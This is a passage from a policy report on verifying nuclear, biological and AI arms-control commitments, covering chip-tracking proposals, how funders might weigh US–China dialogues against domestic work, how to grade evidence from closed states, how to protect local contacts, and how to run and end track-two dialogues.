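Diplomacy has since restarted without inspections. After their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits, but also that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have met quietly about the testing allegations, and that Washington has been pressing for each country to visit the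 other's nuclear sites. Even a few visits would be new, because China has never accepted inspections like those under New START.

Inspections did not keep Russia in the treaty, but Russia had to stop them openly, so the Americans knew when they could no longer inspect its warheads and could plan for that. In the biological case, the Americans spent more than a decade unsure whether there was a violation.

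### What outsiders can see

Limits on missiles are easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, partly because a missile silo takes months to build and has one purpose, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

| Object | Observable sign | Method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Excavation, fences and loading equipment | Satellites, plus inspections if a treaty allows them | Whether a silo holds a missile, and how many warheads are on it |
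| Nuclear command software | Almost none, apart from official statements and exercises | Comparing procedures and questioning officers | The software itself, which engineers can change overnight |
| Biological laboratories | High-security buildings and unusual outbreaks of disease | Declarations, visits, defectors and medical detective work | The purpose of work that could be either defensive or offensive |
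| AI data centres | Power lines, cooling equipment and chip purchases | Satellites, energy and customs records, and inspections | What the chips are computing, and who is renting them |
| AI models | Answers to users and results of tests | Testing before release, and matching the released model to the tested one | Secret copies, and abilities that testers fail to find |

China's new silo fields illustrate the first row, since foreign researchers were able to find them in satellite images but still can't be sure what is in them.

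Laboratory inspections can also produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, five of which do weapons work. They correctly accuse four of the five but wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent ones. Of the roughly 54 laboratories they accuse, only four, or about 7%, are guilty. A government caught cheating can therefore plausibly claim that the inspectors made a mistake.

Commitments about nuclear command software are the hardest to check. Su and colleagues point out that in China the term "nuclear command system" refers mainly to software, while the American definition includes a wide range of infrastructure. An agreement to keep AI out of such systems would therefore cover different things in each country. Militaries are also unlikely to show their code to a rival, because it might reveal how to disable the system.

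### Checking an agreement on AI

No international agreement yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers are working out how to check compliance with one. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted the possible methods by how much cooperation they need. A rival can study satellite images, energy use and customs records without permission, but needs permission to inspect data centres or chip factories. Other methods require changing the chips so that they report their location or how they are being used.

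Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Epoch AI has estimated the power of such sites by measuring their cooling equipment in satellite images. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out in 2023:

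1. Governments keep track of advanced chips, so that nobody can quietly collect thousands of them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes, but it does not reveal the model.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
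4. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The developer must match each one to a declared training run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record is genuine.

If 5% of the chips in a declared data centre had done forbidden work, inspectors who sampled 100 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). They would have no chance if the chips were in a building they didn't know about. That is a serious problem in China, where smuggled chips may supply about a third of all computing power.

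Checking the location of chips could help verify commitments. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted server within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A fast response to a nearby server from a chip in Kuala Lumpur could therefore show that nobody had moved it to Beijing. A slow response doesn't establish where the chip is, because delays can occur on any network. Nvidia had built optional location software by the end of 2025, but smugglers would be unlikely to install it.

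The broadest recent study, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues in 2025, finds six largely independent ways to check compliance that states could eventually combine. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If all six were combined, a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat them all at once. However, Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them.

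Any such system would gradually weaken as better training methods cut the number of chips needed for a given model. If that number fell tenfold a year, a run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 900 in two years, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller buildings.

Finished models are harder to track than chips because even one as large as Z.ai's GLM-5.4 fits on a single hard drive. A fingerprint can confirm that a company released the same model it had tested, but it can't rule out a second copy that lacks safeguards. AI companies would also fear for their trade secrets, as Pfizer did. The Pfizer visits suggest that governments should design inspections with industry before sending inspectors.

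### Are unverifiable promises worth anything?

Many current promises have no checks, including the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons and, as far as public accounts show, the new AI alert channel. Russia told members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a 2026 report that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. This commitment is clearer than anything Russian commanders had said before, but foreigners cannot check it.

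Some American officials see little value in promises like these. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. The best evidence for this view is the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not stop the Soviet programme and may have made its accidents more dangerous. Officials in Sverdlovsk could not admit what had leaked without admitting a treaty violation, so they warned residents about contaminated meat instead.

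Demanding strict verification also has a drawback, because it can rule out partial checks. The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention as inadequate, and 25 years later the convention still has no inspectors.

Defenders of unverifiable promises argue that such promises shape a government's internal rules. The American armed forces have groups that review programmes for compliance with treaties, so an officer whose project might break a treaty may have to satisfy them even if no foreigner finds out. For this to work, someone inside the government must be able to object and survive. In the Soviet Union, nobody who opposed the biological programme had that power. It is unclear whether a Chinese officer could cite the 2024 statement to stop a project, or whether anyone in Russia could use the 2026 one.

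The other argument is that a promise creates grounds for complaint. The convention allowed Bush and Thatcher to accuse Gorbachev of breaking his country's word, rather than just object to his laboratories, while he was trying to build trust with the West. This argument has better support than the first, although the complaint came 17 years after Biopreparat's founding and depended on a defector. Russia's accusations against Ukraine show that a government can also use the complaint procedures for propaganda.

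Outsiders can put more trust in a promise they cannot verify when insiders might reveal that the government has broken it. Pasechnik and Alibek, who had both worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, did more to expose it than any satellite. Inspectors used their accounts to decide which buildings to visit and which explanations to doubt. Russia has since made it a crime to disclose anything about the programme.

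## Choosing and carrying out work under these limits

A funder with $800,000 to spend on nuclear risk could pay for about four meetings between American and Chinese experts, or for a team in Washington to look for weaknesses in America's missile warning system. Nobody knows the odds that either project would make the world safer, but even rough guesses show what the choice depends on.

### Dialogue abroad or work at home

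The percentages in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose the dialogue has a 30% chance of reaching someone with the power to decide, a 10% chance of then changing a decision, and a 30% chance of seeing that decision carried out. Its chance of success is 0.9% (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3). Work on one's own government might have a 50% chance of reaching a decision-maker, the same 10% chance of changing a decision, and a 60% chance of seeing it carried out, or 3% overall. If both projects cost the same, the dialogue is the better choice only if its success would cut the risk more than 3.3 times as much as success with one's own government.

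Costs are better documented. Founders Pledge reports that its dialogues usually cost $100,000 to $300,000 per session. In *Taking Stock*, Roberts (2020) puts Pentagon spending on 22 nuclear meetings with Chinese experts at about $5 million, or roughly $227,000 each. If four sessions at $200,000 each buy a 0.9% chance of success, a success costs about $89 million on average. At the same price, the home project's successes would cost about $27 million each.

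The table changes one guess about the dialogue at a time. The last column gives the risk reduction a successful dialogue would need, as a multiple of the reduction from a successful $800,000 home project.

| Guess about the dialogue | Pessimistic | Starting value | Optimistic | Advantage it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a decision-maker | 10% | 30% | 60% | From 10 times down to 1.7 |
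| Chance of then changing a decision | 1% | 10% | 20% | From 33 times down to 1.7 |
| Chance that officials carry it out | 10% | 30% | 60% | From 10 times down to 1.7 |
| Cost of a session | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | From 5 times down to 1.7 |

Of these four, the chance of changing a decision matters most, because a sensible guess about it could be wrong by the largest factor. Chinese generals and Rocket Force officers took part in the Pentagon's meetings, so American ideas probably came close to people with power. But when Washington invited Beijing to official nuclear talks, the Party declined, although its own experts had apparently all advised it to accept. One failure is weak evidence, since a project with a 10% chance of success fails nine times in ten, but it shows that good access may not bring influence.

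Changing policy at home is hard too. Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part in the meetings, found that American policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed about China. If the home project had only a 3% chance of changing a decision, its overall chance would be 0.9%, the same as the dialogue's, and the dialogue would need no advantage to match it. But access is easier to get at home. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a Washington project on uncrewed and autonomous weapons that received two donations of $100,000. Its workshop drew serving officials and high-ranking officers. One participant thought the group had spent more hours that day on preventing accidental escalation with such weapons than everyone before them combined.

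The largest unknown, which the table omits, is how much a success would lower the risk. Persuading China to confirm every missile warning with two kinds of sensor might lower it fifty times as much as another review of the American system, which already uses two. A jointly written list of definitions might lower it a tenth as much as the review. Those guesses differ by a factor of 500, so a funder should choose the subject of a dialogue before estimating its exact odds of success. A new dialogue also adds less when its subject is already crowded. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and a thirteenth might mostly bring together people who have already met.

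The chance of doing harm can reverse the result. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of backfiring, and that a backfire would raise the risk by as much as a success would lower it. The home project would still reduce the risk on balance (3% − 2% = 1%), but the dialogue would increase it (0.9% − 2% = −1.1%). If a backfire did only a tenth as much harm, the dialogue would keep most of its value (0.9% − 0.2% = 0.7%). Projects that rarely succeed therefore need unusually good protection against mistakes.

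Dialogues can backfire. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, warn that experts who hear how dangerous AI could become may decide that their own side should build it faster. They say they have repeatedly seen people react this way. Participants can also lose influence at home, because foreign ideas attract suspicion there.

A dialogue may also improve decisions at home, a benefit the calculation leaves out. American officials used the nuclear meetings to try out ideas and learn how Chinese experts thought. If a dialogue had even a 1% chance of improving an American decision, and that improvement was worth as much as success in Beijing, the dialogue's value would more than double.

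### What helps whatever Moscow or Beijing decides

Some measures reduce risk even if the other government refuses to talk, cheats or changes its mind. The clearest example is making one's own nuclear command system safer. The United States can protect its sensors against hacking, give officers more time to check an alarm and practise for the failure of a warning satellite. In December 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command systems. These safeguards also protect people in Russia and China, who would be the first victims of an American mistake.

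Pandemic defences have the same advantage. Sewage monitoring, clean indoor air, good masks and faster vaccine production help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a weapon, so a health ministry can invest in them without knowing whether Russia still has a biological weapons programme. But the security dilemma applies here too. Founders Pledge warns that stockpiling could prompt a rival to start an offensive programme, so governments should publish what they buy and why.

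Officials can also prepare to limit a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off. Founders Pledge favours this work in its guide for philanthropists, partly because other funders have neglected it, possibly for ideological reasons. After the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field, philanthropists were spending only about $30 million a year on nuclear risk as a whole. A small grant could pay for a study of how two governments might agree to stop fighting after losing some of their leaders and communications.

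A government controls only part of a crisis link. It cannot make its rival answer the phone, as the Pentagon learned after the balloon incident in 2023. But it can have its own end ready in case the other side calls, by staffing it at night, hiring interpreters who know the technical terms, installing equipment that works when ordinary networks fail, and deciding in advance who may send a message.

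A government can also clarify its own position. Chinese experts spent years asking whether the United States accepts mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could always retaliate against the other, but Washington never answered. Roberts also found that the number of American specialists on these questions had barely grown in 15 years, while the number in China had increased. Officials in Washington could work on both problems without China's cooperation.

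Many other measures need a partner. Outsiders cannot inspect Russian warheads without Russia's permission or force Chinese companies to test their models. Even small fixes to existing agreements can require both sides' consent. The Washington project found that US–China rules from 2014 on encounters at sea appear to define "military vessel" in a way that leaves out uncrewed boats. The United States could promise on its own that its armed autonomous boats will not fire first, but changing the definition would require China's agreement.

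Founders Pledge recommends "robust diversification" because funders often cannot find out which nuclear projects work. A funder could start with measures that need no foreign consent, then support dialogue on questions that only Moscow or Beijing can settle. Spending everything on domestic projects would be a mistake if the largest remaining danger were a decision made in Beijing.

### Grading what comes out of closed systems

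Researchers have to work with sources that are incomplete in different ways.

| Source | What it is good evidence of | Main trap | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | What a government wants others to believe, and which phrases its officials must use | Propaganda, or a translation that loses a distinction | Compare the original wording with earlier versions |
| Military journals | What officers are debating | An author who wants a bigger budget or is showing loyalty | Find out the author's job and whether later orders used the idea |
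| Interviews | How an institution works from day to day | Rumour, fear and self-promotion | Ask how the person knows, then find someone with different interests |
| Leaks | What officials write when they expect privacy | Forgery, or a leaker who released only some of the documents | Check names, dates and formats, and ask who benefits |

Grading each claim is better than grading each document. NATO armies grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. Suppose a Chinese colonel writes in a military journal that software should take over part of missile warning. The article is excellent evidence of what the colonel is willing to argue in public but poor evidence of what the Rocket Force will do, and a single grade would hide that difference.

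Conclusions need a probability, a separate statement of confidence and an account of what evidence would change them. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for chances of 55 to 80% and rate confidence by the quality of the evidence. An invented example might read: "China is likely (about 65%) to have an officer check every missile warning in 2030. Our confidence is low, because we have only two official texts and one interview. If we found a training manual that left the check to software, we would lower our estimate to 30%."

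### How shrinking access distorts findings

Chinese sources have become harder to reach. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. That July a revised counter-espionage law took effect. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests, a phrase it didn't define. A researcher who downloads a provincial report on power supplies for data centres can't be sure whether the law covers it.

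When foreign researchers lose access to Chinese sources, they can mistake the loss for a change in Chinese views. Suppose Chinese scholars write 100 papers on nuclear policy, 40 of them critical of the official line. Foreigners then lose access to half the papers, including 35 of the critical ones. Only five of the 50 papers they can still read are critical, so the share of critical papers they see falls from 40% to 10% even though none of the scholars has changed their mind. To avoid this error, researchers can keep dated copies of what they find, record which databases they searched and compare only collections that were open in both periods.

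In Russia the law affects people more directly. Since 2015 prosecutors have been able to declare a foreign or international body an "undesirable organisation", and they have used this power against the Atlantic Council, Bard College and The Moscow Times, among others. Russians who take part in such an organisation's work, which can include sharing a link, risk a fine and, for a repeat offence, up to four years in prison. Western researchers therefore hear more from government supporters, whom Moscow allows to talk, and from exiles, who may not have worked inside the system for years. A point that both groups make deserves more weight than one that only one group makes.

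### Protecting the people who help

This work can put local contacts at greater risk than foreign researchers, who can usually go home. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five employees, all Chinese. The last of them was released in 2025. Participants in the US–China nuclear dialogue also told Roberts that taking part carried professional and sometimes personal risks.

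Before contacting anyone, a researcher should ask whether a public document could answer the question. If an interview is necessary, the contact should choose the time and the means of communication, because a secure messaging app may itself attract attention. The researcher should keep names in a separate file, if they record them at all. Leaving out a name may not hide the person, since a description such as "a retired physicist from Novosibirsk who attended a 2019 meeting in Geneva" could fit only one person.

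Since 2022, Russian law has made it a crime to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or organisation against Russia's security, punishable by up to eight years in prison. A confidential interview, which would protect a source in most countries, could therefore look like evidence of guilt. Some Russian scientists are safer talking openly about published work, while others are safe only if they are not interviewed at all.

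An interviewee's consent isn't enough, because people who want to help may underestimate the danger, and they can't consent for colleagues whom police might question next. Risks also change after an interview, so researchers should check again before publishing and remove identifying details if conditions have worsened, even if that means losing the study's best quotation.

### Running a dialogue

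Whom to invite to a dialogue depends on its purpose. A channel for crisis messages needs the same well-connected people every time, while developing a better test for AI models needs engineers. Guest and colleagues also recommend people who follow the rules and will look beyond official positions. Inviting some hawks makes it harder for critics to dismiss the group as naive. Founders Pledge adds that it is important to include Republicans on the American side, because a dialogue with only Democrats may lose its audience after an election.

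No location is perfect. Guest and colleagues suggest neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, where participants may speak more freely. The nuclear meetings alternated between Beijing, where Americans could see senior Chinese officials, and Hawaii, which was less formal and left both delegations equally jet-lagged. Founders Pledge defends spending on good hotels and business-class flights, arguing that important people may not come without them and that the best conversations often happen over dinner. That is plausible, but organisers also benefit from this spending, so a funder should ask which guests the extra money would bring.

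Organisers should agree the agenda in writing beforehand. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Organisers should also prepare shared definitions of key terms. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that Chinese experts avoided the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail. The two sides had to write shared glossaries before they could discuss much else.

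Meetings on subjects where the two sides already have common ground are more likely to go well, but they may leave less to change. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents and sets aside the most sensitive subjects. Santoro argues that the nuclear dialogues spent too much time explaining positions and too little solving problems, and recommends studies that American and Chinese experts write together.

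Participants should assume that the other side will report everything they say. Before the meeting, organisers can tell them to leave their usual laptops at home and to avoid gossip about colleagues' debts or grievances, which an intelligence officer could exploit. The risk continues after the meeting. In 2020 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington to working for Chinese intelligence. He had used a fake consulting firm to find Americans who would write reports for money. A participant who later receives a flattering offer of paid research should tell the organiser.

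Debriefing works best if participants write down what they heard before discussing it, because otherwise the most confident speaker can shape everyone's memory. Their notes should separate a delegate's words from their own interpretation. If a delegate claims that China has built a remarkable new system, participants can ask for evidence or pass the claim on as unconfirmed. Hearing the same claim at two dialogues adds little evidence if both Chinese delegations received the same talking points. Organisers could compare notes to spot such repetition, but Founders Pledge finds that they rarely coordinate.

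Technical discussions can reveal more than the participants intend. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for biological or nuclear knowledge may reveal national secrets, and that a partner could hide a back door in jointly built software. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, suggest safer subjects, such as how companies organise risk assessments, where to set red lines and how to detect an AI system that is behaving strangely. They think the danger of leaks is easy to exaggerate, since researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. They also advise against dwelling on military uses of AI, which is sensible for a meeting of company engineers, but it means that missile warning needs a separate meeting with different people.

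Organisers should also consult a lawyer about at least four kinds of rules:

- The Logan Act of 1799 bars private Americans from negotiating disputes with foreign governments without permission. Prosecutors have brought only two cases and won neither, but organisers should keep their own government informed and make clear that nobody speaks for it.
- Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese engineer can count as an export even in a California hotel. Published research is generally exempt.
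- Sanctions may forbid paying the travel costs of someone from a listed Russian institute.
- China has required foreign non-profit groups since 2017 to register with the police or to work through a Chinese partner that files the paperwork for each temporary activity.

### When to stop

A dialogue can take years to become useful. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) judges that the benefits of nuclear meetings are modest and come slowly. Hass says the Brookings AI dialogue progressed unevenly over seven years, with unproductive meetings followed by sudden progress. One unproductive session is therefore a poor reason to stop, and a funder who pays for only one may get little more than prepared statements.

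The following signs are more serious, especially if several appear together:

- The other side sends less senior or less relevant people two or three times in a row.
- Delegates repeat old statements, and nobody learns anything they could not have read.
- After two years, the organiser cannot name one official in either country who has used anything from the meetings.
- The partner keeps asking for controlled technology, or uses the meetings mainly for publicity.
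- The organiser has stopped telling the funder bad news.

If local participants face threats or arrest because of the project, the organiser should stop at once, even if the work looks promising. For the other signs, the funder and organiser should agree on thresholds before the first meeting, while neither has much pride invested. They should ignore money already spent and consider only whether the next $200,000 would achieve more here than elsewhere.

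The end of the Pentagon's meetings shows how hard the judgement can be. The Pentagon had good reasons to reconsider them, since fewer senior Chinese officers were coming, the Americans were learning less from each session, and the Chinese organisers had trouble getting permission to host. But it also wanted to carry out its threat to end unofficial talks if Beijing kept refusing official ones. It withdrew its support in 2019, and Beijing did not agree to the regular official dialogue that Washington wanted. When foreign researchers found the new missile silos two years later, the two countries had lost their main forum for asking about them.

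A funder can often make a dialogue smaller instead of ending it. NTI (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, at a centre their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier. Official cooperation on the subject has stalled, but the experts have kept meeting since 2018. If even a small meeting is no longer worth the money, two people who trust each other can still exchange a message every few months, provided this is legal and safe for both.
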